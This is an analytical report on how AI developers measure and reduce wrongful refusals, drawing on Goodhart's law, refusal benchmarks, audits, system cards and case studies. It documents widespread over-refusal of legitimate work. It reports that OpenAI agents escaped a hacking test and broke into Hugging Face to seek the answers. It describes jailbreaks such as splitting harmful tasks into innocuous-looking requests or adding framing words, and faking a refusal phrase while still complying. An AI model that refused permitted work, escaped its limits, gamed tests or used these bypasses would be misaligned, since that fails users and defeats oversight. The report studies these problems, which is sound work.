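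In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people had grouped under that name. In its basic model, a decision-maker cannot observe the real goal *G* and accepts only options that score above a cutoff on a measure *M*.

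*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because *M* is *G* plus some noise, so choosing a high *M* also chooses lucky noise. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that refuses the most harmful test prompts. Part of the winner's lead is luck with those particular prompts. If the quality of the versions and the noise both follow a bell curve, and the noise averages zero, the expected quality of a version that scores *m* is

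$$E[G \mid M = m] = \mu + (m - \mu) \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where *μ* is the average over all versions. If luck varies as much as real quality, a version that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better. This is disappointing but harmless, since a higher score still means a better model on average.

That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in real quality, a better score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers. The model that refuses everything, and so gets a perfect score on harmful prompts, is an example of a very large error.

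*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the measure tracks the goal in the usual range but not beyond it. A model that goes from refusing 50% of harmful prompts to refusing 90% has probably learned to recognise requests for ransomware. But once it refuses 99%, the harmful prompts it still answers may look almost the same as legitimate ones, and the easiest way to reach 99.9% is to refuse a whole topic, such as every question about how software stores passwords.

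*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to reflect. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters her students' marks. Some safety tests count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "Sorry, I cannot". A developer could raise a model's score by training it to open with that phrase, even if the model then gave the harmful instructions it was asked for.

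*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when other people respond to the measure. Suppose 100 attackers and 1,000 security staff each send one request containing the word "exploit", and a filter blocks them all. About 9% of the blocks are correct. Once 90 of the attackers learn to avoid the word, only about 1% are correct. The security staff keep using it because they have no reason to disguise their work, so the total number of blocks falls only from 1,100 to 1,010.

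Incentives inside a company can have a similar effect. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the reward. A safety team judged by its catch rate has a reason to fill the test set with harmful prompts that are easy to catch.

### How far a developer can push a proxy

Developers commonly train chatbots with a *reward model*, an AI system that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used its judgements to train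 smaller, less accurate reward models, and then optimised answers to score highly on those.

At first the proxy score and the gold score rose together. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. One of their methods was simply to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of difference. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. At twice that distance the improvement is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than with no optimisation.

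Gao and colleagues fitted this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held when they checked it with up to 60,000. They note that regressional Goodhart, under the usual assumptions about noise, can't explain the fall, because it only makes the improvement smaller than expected. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model that has seen good long answers in training may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

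*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in some newer training methods that use human preferences directly, even though they have no separate reward model. A formula from the 2022 paper fits the effect well. Correcting for answer length did not remove it and may have made it worse.

More data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

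$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds roughly the logarithm of *M*, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a million to double the safe value of *K*, and the best achievable improvement would rise by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with 300,000 comparisons, where the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

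None of these experiments studied refusals, and Gao's and Aouad's both used an AI model as the "true" judge. I think they are a fair warning about trained refusals, because training a model to refuse optimises it against a score in much the same way. They are less relevant to a classifier's threshold, because lowering it changes a single number without retraining anything.

### What triggers a refusal inside a model

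A harmful prompt consists mostly of harmless words. A model trained to refuse requests for help making a fake testimonial video may learn to associate refusal with making videos as well as with fraud. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing only the harmful part from harmful training prompts. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally.

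Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on the harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. With ordinary benign examples mixed into the training, it still refused 71%. The rate was lower, at 45%, for loose paraphrases that shared less of the original wording, which suggests that the wording caused the refusals.

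A second experiment shows how good a score can look while this happens. Xue and colleagues trained the same model on harmful prompts plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions, then measured how often it refused.

| | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of harmful prompts (three test sets) | 80–86% | 0–1.4% | 2.1–8.0% |
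| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would release the model in the middle column, even though it refuses to do arithmetic. Replacing the ordinary examples with a few hundred harmless rewrites of the harmful prompts nearly eliminated the refusals on maths, though a few more attacks succeeded. The model still refused 59% of the benign prompts in the hardest test set.

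I would not expect a commercial chatbot to refuse 96% of maths problems. Xue and colleagues used small models and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They scored the attacks with the same search, so a model that used such a phrase in every reply would have scored as perfectly safe. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but we can't use it to reliably estimate how large the effect is in current products.

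A model can learn to refuse harmless prompts even when its training data includes similar prompts with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on gradients, which determine how each training example changes the model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, the gradients from different harmful prompts pointed in similar directions, so their effects added up, while those from harmless look-alikes were more scattered.

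Take a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. Let *m* be the model's preference for refusing it, defined as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. Let $g_{refuse}$ and $g_{help}$ be the gradients that would teach the model each response, and $\bar{g}$ the combined gradient from the harmful prompts. One small training step of size *η* on the harmful prompts changes the preference by approximately

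$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, \langle g_{refuse} - g_{help}, \; \bar{g} \rangle$$

The angle brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way. Chen and colleagues found that $\bar{g}$ resembled $g_{refuse}$ more than $g_{help}$, so each step on harmful prompts tends to make the model more likely to refuse the harmless one too. The correctly labelled examples have the opposite effect, but it may be too weak to compensate. Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal by removing the part of the look-alikes' gradients that overlaps with the harmful prompts' gradients. This supports their explanation, although they changed another part of the training at the same time.

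A single word can also strongly affect whether newer models refuse a prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took benign prompts that eight models had refused and replaced one word in each with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they expected to be unimportant changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the fall.

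In one of the models, adding a word such as "poetic" or "whimsical" cut refusals of benign prompts by 30 points and refusals of harmful prompts by 19. Sensitivity to wording therefore leads models both to refuse benign prompts and to answer harmful ones. Words that Zhang and colleagues picked by hand to suggest authorised, defensive or professional work did not reduce refusals, so adding a word about her job may not help a user get past a mistaken refusal.

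Making a model generally more inclined to refuse doesn't solve this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) identified eleven patterns of internal activity in a model, each associated with a different type of refusal, ranging from safety objections to declining requests too vague to answer. When they strengthened any one of these patterns while the model was running, it refused more benign prompts as well as more harmful ones. The choice of pattern mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. But the model refused nearly everything at the strengths reported, so the patterns may differ more at lower strengths than these results suggest. Training can also change a model more precisely than this method does.

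Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to behave, makes the broader claim that training a model to follow a narrow cautious rule can change its general character. For example, a model that always recommends professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person's needs. The constitution supports the claim with this example rather than an experiment. The studies above show that refusal training also affects requests it wasn't meant for, but they explain this by similarities in wording and internal activity. They don't show that a model draws conclusions about what sort of assistant it is.

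### How far the medical comparison goes

CAST shows that improving a proxy can make an outcome worse, even when the proxy predicts that outcome well. It doesn't show how often this happens. No comparable trial of an AI safety filter seems to exist, so the claim that a particular filter does more harm than good needs its own evidence.

The most obvious difference is that attackers adapt. CAST's findings about encainide should hold for similar patients today, but a finding about a threshold may hold only until attackers work out what the filter blocks. The benefit of a tighter threshold can then fade while the harm to honest users, who don't study the filter, stays the same. A short trial would miss that decline and make the tighter threshold look better than it is.

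A filter also inconveniences its users to protect strangers. In CAST, the patients who stood to benefit from the drug also ran its risks, so the researchers could count deaths in each group and get the net effect. A developer that randomly assigned users to a strict or a loose threshold and followed them up would learn a lot about the users but almost nothing about the potential victims, who aren't in the trial.

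Even a trial that could trace every victim would have difficulty measuring an effect on rare disasters. In CAST, 1,498 patients were enough because 3.5% of the placebo group died within ten months. Suppose one user in a million would cause serious harm under the loose threshold and a strict one would halve that. By the usual formula for sample size, a trial would need about 47 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wrongful blocks are common enough to study with a few thousand users. Evidence about a strict filter's harms will therefore arrive long before evidence about its benefits, and a developer who counts only measured outcomes will tend to loosen the filter too far. A developer could reasonably wait for data on fraud or phishing, which are common, but has to estimate the benefit for pathogens from expert judgement and tests of what the model can do.

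## Testing for wrongful refusals before release

A developer can measure wrongful refusals before release, without waiting for evidence about rare disasters, by giving the model harmless prompts and having someone read the answers. These prompts have to look dangerous enough that a badly tuned model might refuse them. The test also needs harmful prompts, because a model can do best on harmless prompts by answering everything and on harmful ones by refusing everything.

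### Pairing harmless prompts with harmful ones

The 250 harmless questions in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) share words with dangerous ones. They include where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. The researchers changed as few words as possible to make 200 clearly unsafe prompts, turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts the same way and get one wrong.

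Two people labelled each response by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals include answers that begin by declining and then help. Some models ran with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
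| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut the number of safe questions it fully refused from 95 to 35, and the model still didn't fully comply with any unsafe ones. A developer who tested only the unsafe prompts would have seen almost no difference between the two versions. Adding a safety prompt was much more worthwhile for Mistral, which then refused 128 more unsafe prompts and 22 more safe ones. Llama 2's developers dropped the original system prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism.

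Hand-labelling is slow, so Röttger and colleagues also tried two automatic methods. A search for stock phrases counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". GPT-4, used as a grader, found partial refusals in 5.6% of Llama 2's answers to safe prompts, while hand-labelling found them in 21.6%. Both methods ranked the models in the same order as the human labels, so they are good enough for comparing models, but they are poor at finding partial refusals.

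### Writing test prompts by machine

By 2024 the larger Llama 3 model could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing to produce harder prompts in bulk. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and turn each into five that sounded dangerous but were meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A rewrite they flagged could still qualify if another model's answer to it looked harmless. This process produced 80,000 prompts.

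Compared with expert labels, the voting models correctly passed 96% of safe prompts but also passed 16% of harmful ones. If a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, the harmful share of the finished collection would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.16}{0.1 \times 0.16 + 0.9 \times 0.96} \approx 1.8\%$$

or about 1,450 prompts. Cui and colleagues say the true share of harmful rewrites was below a tenth, so this is an upper estimate.

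Those mistakes could matter more in the "hard" subset, about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so selecting for refusals also selects for harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless. If a fifth of the 1,450 mislabelled prompts were in the hard subset, they would make up nearly 30% of it.

The selection also inflates the refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full collection and 99.8% of the hard subset. The hard subset helps to rank models, but developers can't use it to estimate how often users will be refused.

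The choice of judges also affects the labels. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus, the model that disagreed most with the others, off the panel because it called too many prompts harmful. The Claude 3 models then had some of the highest over-refusal rates. They probably were too cautious, since a later Anthropic report also indicated a high rate, but their scores partly reflect disagreement with the panel about which prompts are safe.

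### Do safety and over-refusal rise together?

Cui and colleagues found that, among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same trade-off between versions. The March 2023 version refused 57.4% of the hard safe prompts and the January 2024 version only 12.7%, but the later version refused just 62% of harmful prompts.

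*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that developers can make models safer only by accepting more over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 models with publicly downloadable weights on XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections of text about demographic groups. They collected over 7.1 million responses, and two of the tested models also served as judges, labelling each response. If safety required over-refusal, models that refused more harmless prompts would give fewer harmful answers, and the correlation between the two would be strongly negative. It was −0.032, which is practically zero.

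| Model (OR-Bench results) | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that the two failures are effectively independent goes too far, because it depends heavily on one model. Airavata, built for use in India, refused far more than any other model and still gave many harmful answers. Without it, the published results give a correlation of about −0.4. Ranking all the models, as Cui and colleagues did, gives about −0.3. With so few models, either figure could be due to chance, but a weak trade-off is still possible.

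In the audit, Qwen 2.5 7B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3 8B and answered no more of the harmful ones, so the trade-off between wrongful refusals and harmful answers isn't fixed. The audit did not cover commercial models such as Claude and GPT, and the results may not carry over to them.

A model's score also depends heavily on the test. Jais 7B, a model from the Middle East, refused 3% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but 31% on ToxiGen, one of the collections about demographic groups. Refusal rates can also use different denominators. The audit reports an over-refusal rate of 4.22% for Llama 3 8B on XSTest, which matches 19 refusals out of all 450 prompts but no whole number of refusals out of the 250 safe ones. If all 19 refusals were of safe prompts, the model wrongly refused 7.6% of the safe prompts.

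The two judges agreed almost perfectly about which models over-refused (a correlation of 0.990) but much less about which ones gave harmful answers (0.356). One judge rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to harmful ToxiGen prompts as unsafe, and the other 1.12%. A developer can therefore have a fairly reliable count of refusals without knowing how much they improve safety.

### When the context is a sound

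When an AI model takes audio input, background sound may make it clear that a request is harmless. A demand to know how to kill someone is less alarming if a video game is playing in the background. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined each of 50 background recordings with ten spoken requests that sounded harmful alone but harmless in context. Varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed increased the 500 clips to 3,000. When people checked 50 clips, they judged 92% of the requests harmful alone and 95.3% harmless with the background.

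All twelve models over-refused, at rates from 17.8% to 66.2%. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of the harmless clips and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. The harmful twin of each clip was the same speech without the background. Yang and colleagues combined the two results into one score,

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot c \cdot (1 - f)}{c + (1 - f)}$$

where *c* is the share of harmful clips refused and *f* is the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. A model that refused half of all clips at random would score 50%, and three of the twelve scored less than that.

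GPT-Audio's score implies that it refused about 42% of the harmful clips and 43% of the harmless ones, so the background seems to have made almost no difference to its decisions. Every model refused fewer harmless clips when it also received a written description of the background. Telling GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene first cut its refusals of harmless clips from 43% to 18%. But that comparison leaves out the harmful clips, so the instruction may also have led the model to answer more of them.

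An attacker could also play a recording of a video game to make a harmful request seem innocent. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that a developer may reasonably refuse some innocent requests involving fiction, because fictional framing is an easy jailbreak. Some of the refusals that AOR-Bench counts as mistakes could be worth accepting to prevent jailbreaks, but the benchmark can't measure how many.

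### What system cards count as benign

Anthropic's standard tests include single prompts that are clearly harmless but touch on subjects in its usage policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, says the model rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also describes over-refusal as rare. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production classifiers, so that model's result covers its trained refusals but not classifier blocks.

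For classifier blocks on cybersecurity work, Anthropic used a different definition of benign, counting only purely defensive sessions. It had a language model pick these out from cyber-related traffic sampled from two older Claude models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

These prompts come from real work, which makes them better evidence than machine-written ones, but they probably still understate the problem. The "purely defensive" criterion excludes mixed sessions, such as a penetration tester's, where a filter is most likely to make mistakes. The sample also misses people who had already left because of earlier filters.

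The same system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test of harmful cyber requests, leaving no room to improve. A threshold that is just tight enough and one that is far too tight would both get the top score on a saturated test. To choose between them, a developer would need harder harmful prompts as well as the results on benign traffic.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra improved on both harmful and benign prompts also depends on what the company counts as benign. In one OpenAI example cited by Cui and colleagues, a model should answer a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch out for. Another company might include the same question in its safety margin.

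### A test procedure

The benign prompts should come from real professional work. A developer can sample past traffic, with privacy protections, and ask nurses, chemists and security staff, including people who have stopped using the product, for questions they recently needed answered. The prompts should keep their attachments, log files and typing errors, because a classifier scores those too.

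An expert in the field then writes a harmful version of each harmless prompt, changing as little as possible. A pair counts as correct only if the system answers the harmless prompt and refuses the harmful one, so a system that refuses everything scores zero. Harmless prompts that an attacker would send word for word can't be paired this way and belong in a separate list.

The developer should run the test on the complete product, with its system prompt and classifiers, and then on the model alone. Comparing the results shows whether to retrain the model or adjust the classifiers.

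Results need to be broken down by topic, because an average can hide a topic where the system refuses almost everything. To estimate the overall rate in live use, the developer can weight each topic's false positive rate $f_t$ by its share $w_t$ of benign traffic:

$$f = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

If a system wrongly refuses 10% of toxicology questions and 0.01% of everything else, and toxicology questions make up 0.2% of traffic, its overall wrongful refusal rate is only about 0.03%. Both figures belong in the report, because the overall rate would reassure a manager even though toxicologists would find the 10% rate alarming.

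Results by user group matter for the same reason. The closest figures in the 2026 audit are for groups mentioned in a prompt, which may not include the person who wrote it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6%. In one example from Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. To test user groups directly, a developer would need prompts from people in different jobs and from people writing in a second language.

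Small samples make these breakdowns unreliable. Even if a system refuses none of 300 harmless prompts on a topic, its true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 prompts with no refusals.

Comparing two versions takes fewer prompts if both receive the same ones. Suppose the new version refuses 12 prompts that the old one answered, and answers 3 that the old one refused. If the two versions were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the new version is probably stricter.

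Counting refusals misses answers so vague that the user learns nothing. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant it is. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models without safeguards. A developer with such a version could give it and the safeguarded model the same harmless prompts, then have experts compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the experts consistently prefer the answers from the version without safeguards, the safeguards are making answers worse even when the model doesn't refuse.

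Whole tasks also need testing, since agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) can fail at any step. If each step of a 60-step task has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 26% of tasks will be blocked at least once. The developer should therefore count how many tasks the agent finishes properly.

Harmful tasks need to be tested in the same way as benign ones. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 and reported eleven possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the harmful task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In Anthropic's agent tests, which ran without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models tested, but it also refused malicious tasks least often, so testing only one kind of task would have given a misleading result.

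Experts should settle disputed labels. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary human workers labelled prompts less accurately than the panel of AI models, because many prompts need specialist knowledge. A toxicologist can tell whether a question about a lethal dose is routine, but not whether answering it would help a poisoner more than a textbook does. If two experts still disagree, the developer should keep the prompt and report it as disputed, because dropping such prompts would make the test easier where the system is most likely to fail.

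### When the over-refusal score becomes the target

An over-refusal score is a proxy too, so developers can improve it without helping users. Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions but refused 37.7% of OR-Bench's hard ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the hard prompts were selected for being refused, but it shows that a good score on one test may not carry over to another. Röttger and colleagues warn that their test, XSTest, can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model avoids wrongful refusals in general.

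Prompts that measure over-refusal are also convenient for training. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses a language model to alter a prompt so that it stays harmless but triggers a refusal, and to explain why it is harmless. Its full title presents the method as a way to both measure and reduce over-refusal. Training on such prompts may help, as training on a few hundred harmless rewrites did in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. But a low refusal rate on similar prompts after training may show only that the model has learned to recognize their style.

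Machine-written prompts have a recognisable style. One OR-Bench prompt is a request for help getting into restricted data "in a legal and authorized manner", even though Cui and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote it to avoid words like "legal". Few people with real authorisation would phrase it that way. A model that learns to comply when a prompt contains such phrases will score better on the test but will be easier to exploit, because attackers can use the same phrases.

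Test prompts differ from real traffic. Cui and colleagues note that ordinary prompts sampled at random produce very few refusals, which is why researchers write difficult ones. XSTest's prompts are single English sentences, but a security analyst may paste in 2,000 lines of malicious code and ask what it does, and a model that passes every short test can still wrongly refuse that request.

A developer can check whether a score has become a training target by keeping some prompts away from everyone who trains the model and collecting new ones from professionals before each release. If over-refusal falls on the public benchmark but not on the private prompts, the model has probably learned the benchmark. The harmful version of each prompt also needs to be kept private, because the easiest way to lower an over-refusal score is to answer more prompts of every kind, including harmful ones, as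 the later GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

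## Harms that refusal and block rates leave out

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a wrongly refused user lost ten seconds to rephrasing or went without the only advice available in an emergency. To find out, someone has to track what happens to the user after the model declines. Researchers have measured how often models refuse certain legitimate users, and one company has described how blocks hindered it after a real attack. Many claims about patients, people in crisis and users who leave for other tools are supported only by argument.

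### Security teams

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 exchanges from the contest between defenders and language models. Every request came from a legitimate defender, so they treated every refusal as a mistake. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

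The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current products. The count includes deflections and vague answers as well as flat refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary on Scale's website, nevertheless describes the whole 12.2% as "outright refusal".

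| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off insecure settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues don't report how many requests each task included. A rate of 43.8% could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 140 out of 320, and 7 out of 16 would be very weak evidence.

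The refusal figure for malware analysis is probably too high. Refusals were detected by searching for set phrases, and one search matches any answer containing "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well include.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, half of which the search had flagged as refusals. The published agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals and that 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow for the overall rate, because the search left far more responses unflagged than it flagged. If the same error rates held for the whole contest, the search wrongly counted about 100 of its 291 refusals and missed about 100 real ones. The total would then be about right, but the breakdown by task could still be badly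 wrong.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But these rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word and that those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so the other 250 or so must have had a different trigger.

Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict refusals. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Given one refused request and one answered request, it identified the refused one 83% of the time. A classifier that used only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation managed 57%, little better than guessing. The models therefore seem to refuse requests that resemble attacks in meaning, even when the wording is mild. Teaching a model to ignore the word "exploit" would not help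 most of the defenders whose requests were refused.

The models also refused more often when a request claimed that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, and 11.6% of the others. They refused 50% of requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten of these.

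Campbell and colleagues then removed the claim of authorisation from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the rate could hardly have risen, because a model had already refused these requests. Models also vary their answers at random, so some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. It is safer to conclude that claiming authorisation doesn't help than that it makes refusals more likely. Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit from adding words that suggest authorised work.

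It is reasonable for a model to give such claims little weight, since an attacker can make them too. One refused request from the contest was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The stated purpose was to train the team, but the same tool would be useful to an attacker. Trusted access doesn't rely on such claims.

Campbell and colleagues measured refusals, not harm. They describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. A student who met a refusal could often rephrase the question or look up the answer. An AI agent defending a network by itself might not have those options, and Campbell and colleagues argue that it could leave the system exposed while reporting the task complete. This is plausible, but they tested only single exchanges.

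### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI later said the agents were its own. They had escaped from a test of hacking ability and were searching Hugging Face's systems for the answers. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

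Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes the investigation. The investigators wanted a language model to reconstruct the attack from the intruder's log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

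Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first, but its longer report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini quotes the report as saying that they "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. Anthropic's list of benign uses for Fable 5 includes incident response and taking malware apart. By the company's own standard, then, Fable's blocks were either mistakes or harmless work blocked to maintain a safety margin.

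Hugging Face did not say in its first account how much time it lost. The company wrote that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but it was comparing GLM-5.2 with manual work, not with a commercial model that cooperated. It published the account on a Thursday, after detecting the intrusion and analysing the log that same week, so the failed and successful attempts together took no more than about four days. The delay itself may have been as short as an hour.

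It is also unclear whether the intruder still had access when the models refused. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, spoke as though it might have. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or its account flagged during an active incident. Delangue's business is built on open models and he has opposed restrictions on them, so he has an interest in telling the story this way. But his point about accounts is a good one, because a flag could hinder a responder far more than one blocked request, and a block rate doesn't count flags.

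The refusals probably mattered less than Hugging Face's own failure to catch the attack. According to noze, the company's systems did not rate the alerts as severe enough, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. The refusals affected the later effort to reconstruct what the intruder had done, which still matters because a company that doesn't know which passwords an intruder took can't be sure it has replaced them all.

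Hugging Face had engineers who could run GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware during an emergency. A hospital or a small firm might not, and the same blocks could harm it much more. This is a reasonable guess, but the Hugging Face case can't confirm it. Switching to GLM-5.2 also had an advantage for Hugging Face, because the attack data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. The company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

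A single documented case can't establish how often this happens. Security teams that got the help they asked for had little reason to publish an article about it, and teams that were refused may not have wanted to admit they had been hacked.

### People in crisis and people with health questions

When a security filter blocks an attacker, it protects someone else. In a conversation about suicide, the person at risk is often the user, so a refusal can harm the person it was meant to protect. Suppose a man writes that he has been thinking about killing himself, and the chatbot replies with only a helpline number. A test that counts refusals may record this as a success, whether he calls the number or closes the window and talks to nobody. A fuller answer is also risky, because the chatbot might encourage him to kill himself or describe a method.

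OpenAI has faced complaints that ChatGPT was too permissive and also that it was too restrictive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution over mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems, and said OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions.

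Altman admitted only to over-refusal, not to over-tightening, because he did not say that the restrictions had done more harm than good. He also gave no figures on how many questions had gone unanswered or what the people who asked them did instead.

OpenAI's planned changes were largely about tone and adult content. According to Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, they included a choice of personalities, looser limits on some topics, and erotica for users whom OpenAI judged to be adults. OpenAI intended to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025 but postponed it, then postponed it again in March 2026 without giving a new date. A choice of personalities or access to erotica would not by itself give an adult who asks about suicide a better answer.

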